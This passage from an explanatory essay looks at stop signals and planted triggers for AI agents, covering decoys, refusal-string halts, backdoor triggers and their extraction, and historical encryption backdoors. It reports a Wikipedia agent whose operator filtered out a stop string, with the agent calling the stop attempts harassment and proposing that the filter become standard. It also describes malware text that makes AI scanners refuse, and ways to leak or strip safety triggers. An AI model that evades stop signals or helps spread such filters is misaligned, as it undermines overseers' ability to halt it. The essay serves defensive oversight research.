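Sending a stop signal only after an agent attacks could make it far more selective. On the website where 1% of agents are harmful, about 112 harmless tasks were lost for each harmful run AutoGuard halted. If a decoy caught 90% of the harmful agents and only one harmless agent in a thousand, and the message then worked as well as before, the loss would fall to 112 × 0.001 / 0.9, or about 0.12 harmless tasks per halt. The decoy's figures are invented, but they show how a fairly crude message can become useful if few harmless agents see it.

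How many innocent agents see the stop signal depends on what counts as an attack. One of Mantis's decoys was a login page that an agent could set off only with a well-known database attack. Another was a file server that an agent could set off just by logging in anonymously. With the file server, Mantis gained control of the attacker's computer in nearly every run, compared with about nine in ten with the login page. But logging in anonymously is weaker evidence of bad intent, since some legitimate file servers allow it. The main experiments involved only attacking agents, so they don't show how often an innocent one would be caught.

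A decoy also can't distinguish a criminal from a security tester whose client has asked for a simulated attack. Trapping the tester's agent for an hour would be annoying, but taking over the tester's computer could be a crime. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge the legal and ethical problems of hacking back, and recommend the endless folders as more generally applicable.

### Wikipedia's kill switch

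People have also used a stop signal on a working agent outside the laboratory. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an agent of that name began writing and editing Wikipedia articles in early March 2026. Wikipedia prohibits using AI to write new articles from scratch, and volunteer editors soon spotted its work. The agent admitted that it was built with Claude, so an editor pasted Anthropic's refusal string on its talk page. The agent kept shutting down and went silent, and another editor blocked its account.

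Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the account asked the agent what it had been trying to do. The agent replied at length. Somebody used the string again, and this time it had no effect. The agent called the attempt harassment. An editor searched the history of the agent's published code and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

*The Refusal String Attack*, the agent's own account, explains that the operator had made the software replace the string with harmless text before the model could read it. The agent also proposed making such a filter standard in the open-source program it ran on, which would have protected other people's agents too. So a dependable signal stopped working on this agent within days, without any improvement in the model itself.

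The string had never been very selective. The editors wanted the agent to leave Wikipedia alone, but the string also ended any other work in the sessions that read the talk page. It also misled the people looking for the fault. They saw violations of Anthropic's usage policy in the logs, so they suspected the agent's own conduct and took away its Wikipedia task, but the sessions kept failing.

By contrast, the account block stopped the agent from editing articles without interfering with anything else its operator used it for. The editors later also withdrew its right to post on its own talk page. The block didn't depend on the agent's cooperation or on the model behind it. An operator could get around it by opening another account, but a person who does that can also filter out a stop string.

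The editors were neither clearly overseers nor clearly attackers. They had authority over Wikipedia but not over the agent, so blocking it was within their authority but using the string was not. A shop owner who stopped a stranger's agent entirely to keep it off one page would also exceed their authority.

Anthropic has since removed the string from its documentation. It now includes a category and an explanation with each refusal, which should make a halt much quicker to diagnose. It also advises developers to set up an automatic retry on another Claude model. Retrying is sensible for a business that wants its product to keep running, but it makes a refusal a less dependable stop signal, because the second model may continue the task.

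### Stopping the security guard

Malware authors use stop signals for more harmful ends. The earlier cases of forbidden text in malicious code did not show how well the trick worked. Cohen (2026), a researcher at the security company JFrog, tested it on several AI systems in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*. Cohen had a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through packages of shared code. The file began with text that seemed to concern classified weapons.

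Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis in every set-up Cohen tried. Gemini's filter blocked it when a program called the model directly, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read to the end and pointed out both the malicious code and the planted text.

The planted text did not fool the models behind the blocked answers. Cohen watched some of the answers forming, and they mentioned the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the filter deleted everything and substituted a refusal. A company that makes its model more cautious may, in Cohen's words, have "handed someone a more reliable off switch". The signal did the opposite of what a selective stop signal should do, because it halted the harmless analysis and left the malware untouched.

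SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that related attacks had affected 473 package files since the start of June 2026. Not all of them necessarily carried such text, but one variant containing it infected legitimate tools for biological research and stole passwords and access keys from programmers' computers.

If a scanner treats a missing answer as a clean result, the malware gets through. Cohen advises companies to treat a refusal as no result and pass the file to an ordinary scanner or a person. The planted text can then help expose the malware, because a legitimate package has little reason to contain text designed to disrupt a scanner.

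That advice makes the attack much less dangerous, but an attacker can still halt the model. They could add the same text to a harmless package and have it held for human inspection. If they did this to thousands of packages, the inspectors would have to work through a long queue or start letting packages through unchecked.

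## Can a planted trigger stay secret and survive retraining?

Anyone can post a stop message on a web page, but it works only on models that happen to respond to it. A developer can train its own model to respond to one particular input and tell nobody outside the company what that input is. Overseers can rely on such a trigger only if it stays secret, because otherwise attackers will use it too. It also has to keep working after developers or their customers train the model further, which they often do.

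### Training a trigger

*Backdoor4Good* describes a beneficial backdoor as a rule with three parts. *T* is the trigger, *A* is a check for whether the trigger is present, and *U* is the behaviour that the developer wants. If *f*(*x*) is the model's ordinary answer to an input *x*, the trained model should produce

- *U*(*x*) if *A*(*T*, *x*) = 1
- *f*(*x*) otherwise

Nobody writes this rule into the model as code. The developer trains the model on examples until it behaves as if it were following the rule. Training minimises a loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the desired ones, and here the loss has two parts:

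loss = (error on ordinary examples) + λ × (error on triggered examples)

λ sets the weight of the second part. Both parts are necessary because a model trained only on triggered examples could get a perfect score by refusing every request, and a model trained only on ordinary examples would never learn the trigger.

The researchers trained four fairly small models (7 to 13 billion parameters) on 200 ordinary examples and 200 triggered ones. The models learned to do four things when triggered: refuse harmful requests, write in a set style, identify their owner, and give privileged medical answers. The trigger went in the system prompt, the instructions a model's owner places ahead of the user's message. Training took about two and a half minutes on Llama 3.1 8B. For two of the models, as few as 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough.

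On average, the models showed the trained behaviour about 97% of the time with the trigger and less than 2% without it. The trigger for refusing harmful requests worked every time on all four models. The weakest result was 82%, for privileged answers on Gemma 2 9B. The models' scores on general tests barely changed.

The researchers then trained the models further. Most triggers survived training on everyday instructions and answers, but training on code weakened some. In some models, the refusal trigger was among the more fragile. The weakened triggers mostly stopped working rather than going off at the wrong time. For most purposes, a trigger that doesn't work is better than one that goes off by mistake, but an overseer might not notice the failure until an emergency. Developers train many models on code, so they would have to test the trigger again after every update.

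Triggers can also interfere with one another. When all four were planted in the same model, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 still responded almost perfectly to each. In Gemma 2, the trigger for privileged answers became much less reliable, while the other three kept working. A company that adds a style trigger for its marketing department could therefore accidentally weaken a safety trigger.

Both rounds of further training imitated routine updates. *Backdoor4Good* did not test deliberate attempts to remove a trigger, or attacks by someone who had learned one. The harm from a leak would depend on what behaviour the trigger controls. An attacker who knew the trigger for privileged answers could unlock them if they could write in the system prompt. Ordinary users of a hosted model can't do that, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy can. *Backdoor4Good* favours triggers with a clear meaning, such as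 "[Safety Mode]", which are easier for an honest owner to keep track of, but an attacker could guess them.

### A secret prefix that restores refusals

An earlier method depends much more on secrecy. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples the customer uploads. The company still runs both the training and the finished model. A malicious customer can upload harmful questions with helpful answers, and the model will largely stop refusing harmful requests. Researchers had already done this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 examples, for less than $0.20.

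The company can add examples of refusals to the customer's data, but it may need a lot of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, made do with 11. Their method, also known as BackdoorAlign, works as follows:

1. The company generates a secret prefix of 150 random tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.
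2. It writes 11 harmful questions with refusals as answers, and puts the prefix in front of each example's system prompt.
3. It adds these examples to the customer's data and trains the model.
4. From then on, it puts the prefix in front of the system prompt whenever anyone uses the model.

The customer's harmful examples don't contain the prefix, so the model learns to refuse when the prefix is present. They may even help, because they show the model what to do when the prefix is absent.

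Wang and colleagues attacked two models with 100 harmful examples each and then asked the models 275 harmful questions. The table gives the share of questions the models did not refuse.

| | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3% | 5% |
| After the attack, no defence | 95% | 76% |
| 11 refusals without the prefix | 35% | 60% |
| 11 refusals with the prefix | 4% | 15% |

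This is a large improvement from only 11 examples. The method also worked when the customer hid the 100 harmful examples among 1,000 ordinary ones about summarising conversations. Llama-2 then answered 11% of the harmful questions with the prefix, compared with 72% with no defence.

The protection works only when the prefix is present. When Wang and colleagues left it out after training, Llama-2's figure rose from 4% to 26%. A customer who could download the model would leave the prefix out, so the method suits only models that stay on the company's servers.

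A customer who learned the prefix could add it to their own harmful examples, and training on those examples would teach the model to answer harmful questions even when the prefix was present. Wang and colleagues used random tokens to make the prefix hard to guess, but prefixes made of ordinary sentences worked almost as well: the model answered 7% to 8% of the questions. They did not test what happens if the prefix leaks.

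A leak is a realistic danger because the company sends the prefix to the model with every request, as part of its hidden instructions, and attackers have often got models to repeat such instructions. The company could block any answer that contains the prefix, but a user might ask for it in encoded form or a few tokens at a time.

### Trapdoors in image classifiers

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) planted a weakness in image classifiers to protect them from adversarial examples, and other researchers then attacked this defense. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. With a copy of the classifier, they can work out which tiny pixel changes make "speed limit" more likely, make those changes, and repeat until the classifier misreads the sign.

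Most defences tried to remove or hide the weaknesses that this search finds. Shan and colleagues planted one that was easier to find, which they called a trapdoor. In the example, they would train the classifier to output "speed limit" whenever a picture contained a faint pattern of small squares. The attacker's search would then tend to find this shortcut before any natural weakness.

The trapdoor leaves evidence inside the classifier. As the classifier processes a picture *x*, it computes a long list of numbers, *g*(*x*). Shan and colleagues averaged these lists over many pictures that contained the pattern, and called the result the trapdoor's signature, *S*. A detector raises an alarm if

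cos(*g*(*x*), *S*) > φ

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The defender chooses the threshold φ to limit false alarms to, say, 5% of innocent pictures.

Shan and colleagues tried six kinds of attack on four classifiers, which recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and the faces of 1,283 people. When every possible answer had a trapdoor, the detector caught at least 94% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%. The classifiers' accuracy on normal pictures fell by at most about 1%.

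The attackers in these tests had the classifier but not the detector or the signature. Training the trapdoor out of a copy didn't help them much. Attacks they developed on the cleaned copy fooled the original less than 7% of the time.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Google, then offered to test the defence before its final publication. He broke the basic version within two and a half hours of first looking at the code, as he describes in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020). The detector caught none of his attacks, even with a false alarm rate of 10%.

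Carlini's attack alternated between two steps until it had fooled both the classifier and the detector. While the classifier still gave the right answer, the attack changed the picture to fool it, but only in ways that didn't make the picture look more like the signature. Once the classifier was wrong, the attack made the picture look less like the signature.

This attack used the signature, which the defender was supposed to keep secret, but Carlini also found a way to estimate it. The attacker generates a batch of ordinary adversarial examples, runs them through the classifier and averages the resulting lists of numbers. This works because the trapdoor pulls ordinary attacks toward the signature, so a trapdoor that catches more of them also makes its signature easier to estimate.

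Shan and colleagues confirmed that the basic defence was broken and tried to repair it. They had the detector check a random 5% of the numbers, a selection the defender could keep changing, and they planted several trapdoors for each answer. On handwritten digits, the random selection cut the success rate of an attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90% to about 40%. An attacker who had to estimate the signature succeeded less than 40% of the time against both changes together.

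Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, including Carlini, also broke the repaired version, which used random numbers, in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). At a false alarm rate of 5%, 100% of their attacks succeeded, compared with 2% in the original tests. They assumed that the attacker had full access to the detector, so their result shows that the defence fails without secrecy. Carlini's earlier estimate shows how hard that secrecy was to keep.

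Broken defences are common in this field. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated an attack on another defence from a leading security conference. Changing one character in the evaluation code cut the protected model's accuracy from 92% to 5%. Carlini expects defences for language models to be even harder to evaluate, because no known search method for text is as reliable as the one for images. An overseer could therefore believe for years that a trigger was secure because nobody had attacked it competently.

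An overseer's stop trigger should be harder to discover than a trapdoor, because a trapdoor must be easy to find to catch anyone, while a stop trigger can sit in a model without anyone ever using it.

### Searching a model for its trigger

How hard a planted trigger is to find depends on the trigger and on what the searcher has access to. The most dangerous searcher is one with the model's weights, such as a thief or an AI system that has copied itself.

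One method relies on models' tendency to memorise their training data. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, gets a model to produce text without a prompt, looks for recurring strings and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a trigger that produced a fixed response, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. The scanner may miss a trigger that depends on context, or one that the attacker protected by training the model to ignore inputs that almost match it.

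*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the same idea on a trigger with no fixed wording. The trigger was text expressing an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 samples from the model had anything to do with the trigger. Such a trigger is harder to find by sampling, but it would make a poor stop signal because a fan could set it off by accident.

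Finding a trigger may not even require running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that uses only the weights to rank every token as a possible part of a trigger. On two small models, the top-ranked token was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But a planter who knew about the method could hide the trigger from it without making the trigger less effective, and the method found none of the 16 backdoors hidden this way. The weights still contained traces of the trigger that a better method might detect. Overseers face a similar problem, because they have to plant a trigger before they know what search methods will exist.

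Someone searching for a trigger may not need to find the exact one. *TokenScanner* (2026) examined small add-ons for image generators and found that most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens closely related to it, also activated the planted behavior. If language models behave the same way, a long secret phrase may be easier to find than its length suggests.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more general limit on triggers that a planter installs only by labelling training examples. Suppose the planter trains a model on 1,000 inputs, each labelled as a trigger or not. A searcher who obtains 1,000 similar inputs labelled by the same rule can repeat the training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. A searcher can therefore learn any rule installed this way from no more examples than the planter used, and the planter can't install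 a rule that is too complicated to learn.

Kaneko tested this with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the planter's copy of Qwen2.5-7B classified new lists correctly 91% of the time, and so did the searcher's. Under the complicated rule, the planter multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Both models classified these lists correctly about half the time, as random guessing would.

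Kaneko wrote for people defending models against malicious triggers, but the proof also applies when an overseer plants the trigger and a thief looks for it. The triggers in *Backdoor4Good* and BackdoorAlign come from labelled examples, so neither is protected the way cryptography protects a password.

However, the proof assumes that the searcher has seen examples of the trigger, and an overseer who never uses a trigger provides none. Kaneko also tested searchers who started with only the weights and used an automated tool to propose likely triggers. When a trigger required several strings to be present together, the searchers could learn the rule for up to eight strings, but most attempts failed at ten. A complicated trigger that nobody has used may therefore be fairly safe from current tools. But overseers need to test a trigger to know that it works, and one leaked test record is enough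 to reveal a simple phrase.

Someone who only wants to disable the trigger may not have to find it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions a training method that made models less likely to respond to hidden triggers, even though the people using it didn't know what the triggers were. So *Backdoor4Good*'s results for routine updates can't show how well a trigger would survive someone trying to remove it.

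### A trigger that nobody can forge

A planter who can do more than label examples can protect the trigger much better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company secretly makes the model approve any application that has a small, specific change, perhaps in the last few digits of the amount. The company can then sell approvals to the bank's customers.

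The company does this with a digital signature, the same tool that an overseer can use to authenticate a stop order. It keeps the private key and builds the public key into the model. The model treats one part of each application as a message *m* and another part as a possible signature σ. Its answer is

- whatever the company chose, if σ is a valid signature of *m*
- the ordinary answer otherwise

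This is *Backdoor4Good*'s rule with a signature check in place of the check *A*. An ordinary application almost never contains a valid signature by chance, so the model passes the bank's tests.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a second design, with different guarantees, in which the company runs an agreed training method on agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

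| | Signature check | Tampered random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of neural network |
| Unproved assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices or about patterns in noise are hard |
| Can someone who only queries the model detect it? | No | No |
| Can someone who has the weights detect it? | Possibly | No |
| Can someone who has seen triggers make new ones? | No | Yes |

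A one-way function is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, and much of modern cryptography would fail if they didn't. "No" in the table means no efficient method exists if the assumption holds.

In the second design, the company activates the backdoor by adding the same secret numbers to any input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover those numbers and reuse them indefinitely. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one design could make the backdoor undetectable from the weights and its trigger impossible to copy.

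The signature design prevents attackers from guessing an overseer's trigger. An attacker who knew that a trigger was one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 could try them all in about 42 minutes at 20 a second. A prefix of 150 random tokens is also impractical to guess, but someone might still extract it from the model. With a signature, the model contains only the public key, so even someone who steals all the weights can't produce a valid trigger. Someone who has seen a hundred genuine triggers also can't produce a valid signature for a new message.

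But they could resend a genuine stop order. A model with the check in its weights has no reliable clock or memory, so it couldn't use a date or counter to spot the repeat, as ordinary software can.

The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues concern classifiers rather than chatbots. Kaneko cites later work that built cryptographic checks directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. So the idea extends beyond classifiers, but a developer would have to construct part of the network by hand instead of planting the trigger with a few hundred training examples.

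The signature design can also survive retraining. Most training uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and adjusts the weights accordingly. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into a slightly deeper one that gives exactly the same answers but that gradient descent can't change. The new network has enough redundancy that a small change to any single weight doesn't affect its answers, and so doesn't affect the loss, whatever loss is used.

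This is a much stronger guarantee than *Backdoor4Good*'s experiments provide, but only against gradient descent. Somebody with the weights could edit them directly or remove the part that checks signatures. A customer who tried to fine-tune a frozen network would notice that it learned nothing, so whoever planted the trigger would do better to protect only the signature check.

Owners can also disrupt a trigger without finding it, for example by adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's answers. If the noise is larger than the change that activates the trigger, the trigger should stop working. But a planter who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless for ordinary work.

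### If someone steals the key

A signature protects against guessing but not against theft of the key. If the chance of theft were 5% a year (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one theft in ten years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, however strong the cryptography. Stolen keys are a familiar problem for deliberate back doors in other technologies, and some of the most likely thieves work for the organisation that holds the key.

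After a theft, the overseer needs to replace the public key inside the model. The company can do this on its own servers but not in downloaded copies. If the trigger is designed to resist retraining so that customers can't remove it, even an honest owner can't use ordinary training to replace a stolen key.

Undetectable triggers also make it harder for outsiders to check a model. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must assume it may contain a backdoor, because no amount of testing can rule one out. Their proof doesn't depend on the planter's motives, so a trigger an overseer plants for safety can be just as hard to detect as one planted by a criminal.

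Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its model contains a signed stop trigger. An auditor can ask the developer to sign a test order and watch the model stop. But the auditor can't rule out other triggers by testing, including signed messages that would make the model do something worse. A company that had trained a hidden loyalty into its model could disclose only a harmless trigger.

Auditors would do better to check how the developer trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways a developer could prove that it followed an agreed procedure. The auditor would have to supply or verify the random numbers used in training, because a developer can plant a backdoor by tampering with those alone. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. This approach also works best when everyone agrees on the procedure in advance, but AI companies usually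 design their own and keep much of it secret.

A signature check in ordinary software outside the model avoids most of these problems. Auditors can read the code, and the owner can replace a stolen key quickly. A trigger in the weights, however, goes wherever the weights go, so it might still stop a copy that a thief, or the AI itself, has moved to another computer. But whoever has that copy can search, edit and retrain it for as long as they like, and an overseer can use the trigger only if they can still get a message to the model.

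## What became of deliberate back doors in encryption, phone networks and chips

Because governments and companies have built back doors into phones and computer networks for decades, people can check who ended up using those back doors. A back door in this older sense is a built-in way around a product's normal protections, rather than a behaviour trained into a model.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls, and the US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and AT&T switched to it after the government agreed to buy many of the devices. The chip was supposed to protect calls from everyone except investigators with a lawful wiretap. Its designers called the method key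 escrow because the government kept a copy of the keys.

Each chip had its own secret unit key, *K*, and two agencies each held a share of it. To get the key, investigators combined the shares:

*K* = *K*₁ ⊕ *K*₂

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the shares bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. A single share gives no information about *K*, so a corrupt agency could not have used the back door alone.

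At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of 128 bits, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the key for that call, encrypted with the unit key (80 bits)
- a checksum (16 bits).

The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" common to all the chips. An investigator who intercepted the call would use the family key to read the serial number, send that number to both agencies, combine their shares, and use the result to recover the key for the call.

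The receiving chip decrypted a call only after it received a valid block, to prevent users from leaving the block out. Without the other chip's unit key, however, it couldn't verify the encrypted call key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, so a block of random bits would pass about once in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tries.

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) reported this flaw. Blaze was a researcher at AT&T, and the NSA had given him a sample card to experiment with. A user could have a chip test made-up blocks until it accepted one. The NSA's strong encryption then protected the call, while investigators received a block that was useless to them.

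NIST, the US standards agency, replied in June 1994 with its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It pointed out that the flaw did not help anyone read other people's calls, and quoted Blaze's estimate that exploiting it would add 28 minutes to setting up a call. It also argued that people who wanted to evade a wiretap would probably use a different device or encrypt their calls a second time. This was a fair defence of the chip's security, but the last point was also a damaging admission, because the criminals of most interest to the police could evade wiretaps in the same ways.

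No one is known to have stolen Clipper's escrowed keys, so Clipper is poor evidence that outsiders will steal a back door. In the earlier inequality, Blaze's finding lowered *e*, the chance that a weakness works when its intended users need it, but did not change *q*, the chance that an attacker uses it.

The government abandoned key escrow by the end of the 1990s, and AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even without the flaw, because the growing database of keys would have been an attractive target and the chip made encryption expensive just as software was making it almost free.

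Police also seem to have needed the back door less than they feared. Blaze cites the official US wiretap report for 2010, in which investigators ran into encryption in only 6 of 3,194 cases and recovered the evidence in all 6. They could often get an unencrypted copy from a computer at one end of the conversation. Encryption has become much more common since then, so these figures don't show whether police need a back door today.

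### The Greek phone taps

The people who tapped Greek politicians' phones in 2004 and 2005 used a back door, a wiretapping feature that Ericsson had included in the exchanges it sold to Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. The feature was meant for government authorities with legal permission, and to activate it an operator had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for extra hardware, software and passwords. Both companies said Vodafone had never activated it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Schneier (2006), *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*.

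Intruders activated the feature themselves by planting code that turned on Ericsson's tapping functions and hid the evidence. The Register (2007) reported that the code was about 6,500 lines long and written in a specialist language that few programmers know. Investigators eventually found it in four exchanges, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007). The targets included the prime minister, the defence and foreign ministers, the mayor of Athens, senior military and police officers, activists, journalists and an employee of the US embassy.

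Vodafone had little reason to look for taps that used a feature it had never bought. It found them only because some text messages failed to arrive and it asked Ericsson to find out why. Vodafone's chief executive then ordered the rogue software removed. The company also erased important logs and destroyed the visitor books at one exchange, which made it much harder to find out who was responsible. Greece's privacy regulator later fined Vodafone €76 million.

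In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article with Vasilis Prevelakis, describes how two security specialists reacted to the case. Blaze thought it showed how built-in interception features invite abuse. Steven Bellovin agreed but emphasised logging and proper procedures, which Spinellis found severely lacking. Better records might have exposed the taps sooner, but the intruders were activating a feature that Ericsson had already built.

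### A changed constant in Juniper's firewalls

Encryption depends on random numbers, and someone who can predict them can often work out the keys. CIO reports that in 2007 NIST standardised Dual_EC, a random number generator the NSA had championed. Cryptographers soon noticed that it could contain a back door.

The generator uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s* that changes at every step. It multiplies *Q* by *s* and outputs most of the result. It also multiplies *P* by *s* to get the next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then

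*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

Anyone who knows *d* can recover *sQ* from the generator's output, multiply it by *d* to get the generator's next secret number, and then predict everything the generator produces afterwards. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, so they may have to try up to 65,536 possibilities to recover *sQ*, which a computer can do quickly. Others have no practical way to find *d* from *P* and *Q*.

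Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in its NetScreen firewalls, with its own value for *Q*. In 2012, somebody changed that value. Juniper announced in December 2015 that unknown attackers had added code to the firewalls' software. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that the new *Q* let an attacker decrypt traffic on VPNs, the private connections that companies use between offices. The attacker only had to record the traffic, so victims had no break-in to notice. A separate piece of the added code let attackers log in as administrators.

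Researchers found the altered constant by comparing Juniper's repaired software with earlier versions. The repair restored one number to its old value, and the security researcher Ralf-Philipp Weinmann identified that number as *Q*. By then, anyone with the matching *d* could have been reading customers' traffic for about three years, though nobody outside Juniper knows how much they read.

It is also unclear whether anyone was ever authorised to use this back door. The NSA has not acknowledged putting one in Dual_EC, and nobody has shown that the agency knew the *d* for Juniper's original *Q*. But the generator's design allowed for a back door, so the attackers could install their own by changing a constant instead of writing new encryption software.

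If an AI stop signal depends on a public key, overseers need to be able to replace that key in case someone steals its private counterpart. But an attacker who can replace the key can become the new key holder. The system should therefore check whether a new key is authorized at least as carefully as it checks a stop order.

### Salt Typhoon

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 US law, requires phone companies to help investigators with lawful authorisation tap calls or get call records. In 2024, US agencies discovered that hackers known as Salt Typhoon, whom they linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several phone companies. The hackers affected the networks of AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, among others. China denies the accusation.

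The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, say in a joint statement that the hackers stole customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They say the hackers also copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the hackers obtained information from the systems phone companies use for court-ordered surveillance.

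A list of surveillance targets could be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it may reveal which of the service's agents the Americans have identified. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024) reports that CALEA systems also handle court orders for surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. The official who explained this would not say which foreign intelligence surveillance systems the hackers had reached.

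The official statement on Salt Typhoon doesn't establish that the spies got in through the government's own back door, although people sometimes describe the case that way. The Record reports that the hackers intercepted some calls and texts, but they may have done so without the wiretap systems. They might also have stolen the call records even if no such systems had existed. In the earlier inequality, *L* should count only the extra harm that came from the surveillance systems. That clearly includes the theft of information about court orders, but it may not include the rest of the damage.

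The wider Salt Typhoon campaign still reached more than 80 countries, according to US investigators cited in Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon's Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*. Agencies had been investigating since late spring 2024, and that December they thought the hackers probably still had access.

It was also unclear how far CALEA, the US wiretap law, required companies to secure the access it made them provide. In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the law obliged companies to protect that access from intruders. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, supported the ruling, but the commission reversed it that November.

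### Why security specialists oppose back doors

Fifteen security specialists, including Blaze and Bellovin, set out the general case against back doors in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), when governments were again asking for guaranteed access to encrypted data. The paper raises three main technical objections.

Many encrypted services use a new key for each conversation and then destroy it, so a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages. A service that must keep those messages readable for the police has to store the keys or something that can recover them.

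Another objection is complexity. Every new access feature has to work with a system's existing features, and each combination can introduce a flaw. Outsiders will have trouble finding such flaws if the feature is secret. For example, the NSA employed excellent cryptographers, but a researcher with a sample card found the flaw in the Clipper checksum with fairly simple experiments.

The third is that a store of keys or a central access system attracts powerful attackers, because one break-in exposes many people. The wiretap systems that Salt Typhoon reached were this kind of target. Abelson and colleagues, quoted by the Internet Society, conclude that guaranteed access would give criminals and hostile states new ways to harm the people it is meant to protect.

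The four cases support these objections, but they can't show how often back doors fail, because people write papers about scandals and seldom about a lawful wiretap that worked and stayed secret. The 3,194 wiretaps in Blaze's figures also suggest that police find authorised interception useful.

A failure can go unnoticed for a long time. The Greek taps came to light through faulty text messages, and the changed constant stayed in Juniper's software for about three years. The known cases are probably an undercount, since some intruders will have escaped detection.

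### Controls that people accept

The strongest reply to *Keys Under Doormats* is that people already accept privileged controls in many of the products they use. A phone maker can replace the software on millions of phones. Someone who loses a phone can erase it remotely. A factory worker can stop a dangerous machine by pressing a red button. All of these would be exploitable weaknesses in the sense used here, but few people want to remove them.

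Software updates give the most power to whoever holds the key that signs them. A phone installs an update only if it was signed with the company's private key, so anyone with that key could install spyware on every phone or disable them all at once. In 2020, hackers slipped malicious code into updates that the software company SolarWinds then signed and sent to thousands of customers. Companies kept using signed updates because leaving known flaws unrepaired would be worse.

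These controls tend to be more open than the failed back doors were. Phone owners know that their phones accept updates, and researchers can examine how a phone checks a signature. Only the private key has to be secret. The government announced the Clipper chip but classified its cipher and the details of its checksum, so outside researchers couldn't examine the design before AT&T built a product around it.

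Companies can also revoke a stolen signing key and send out a new one, as long as the device is still online and the thief hasn't already changed the key. Juniper's customers couldn't revoke *d* because they didn't know that anyone had it.

Consent matters too. The owner of a phone can usually choose whether to turn on remote wiping, whereas neither Vodafone nor its subscribers had agreed to the Greek taps. A suspect will never consent to a wiretap, so consent can't be required for every control. But a company that runs an AI system can consent to a stop control on its own computers, whatever the AI would prefer.

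The red stop button on a factory machine is acceptable mainly because its effect is limited. Anyone on the factory floor can press it without a key, but a saboteur has to be in the building and can stop only one machine. Adding a password would reduce false stops, but somebody might lose an arm while it was being entered.

People also usually notice when someone misuses a stop control. A factory manager can see that a machine has stopped, but the Greek prime minister couldn't hear the tap on his phone. All four back doors exposed information or were supposed to, and none was an off switch, so they are better evidence against a secret method for making an AI reveal information than against an openly documented way of stopping it. Even when people notice a halt, they may not know its cause, as in the twelve-hour search after the refusal string stopped the Wikipedia agent.

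### Kill switches in AI chips
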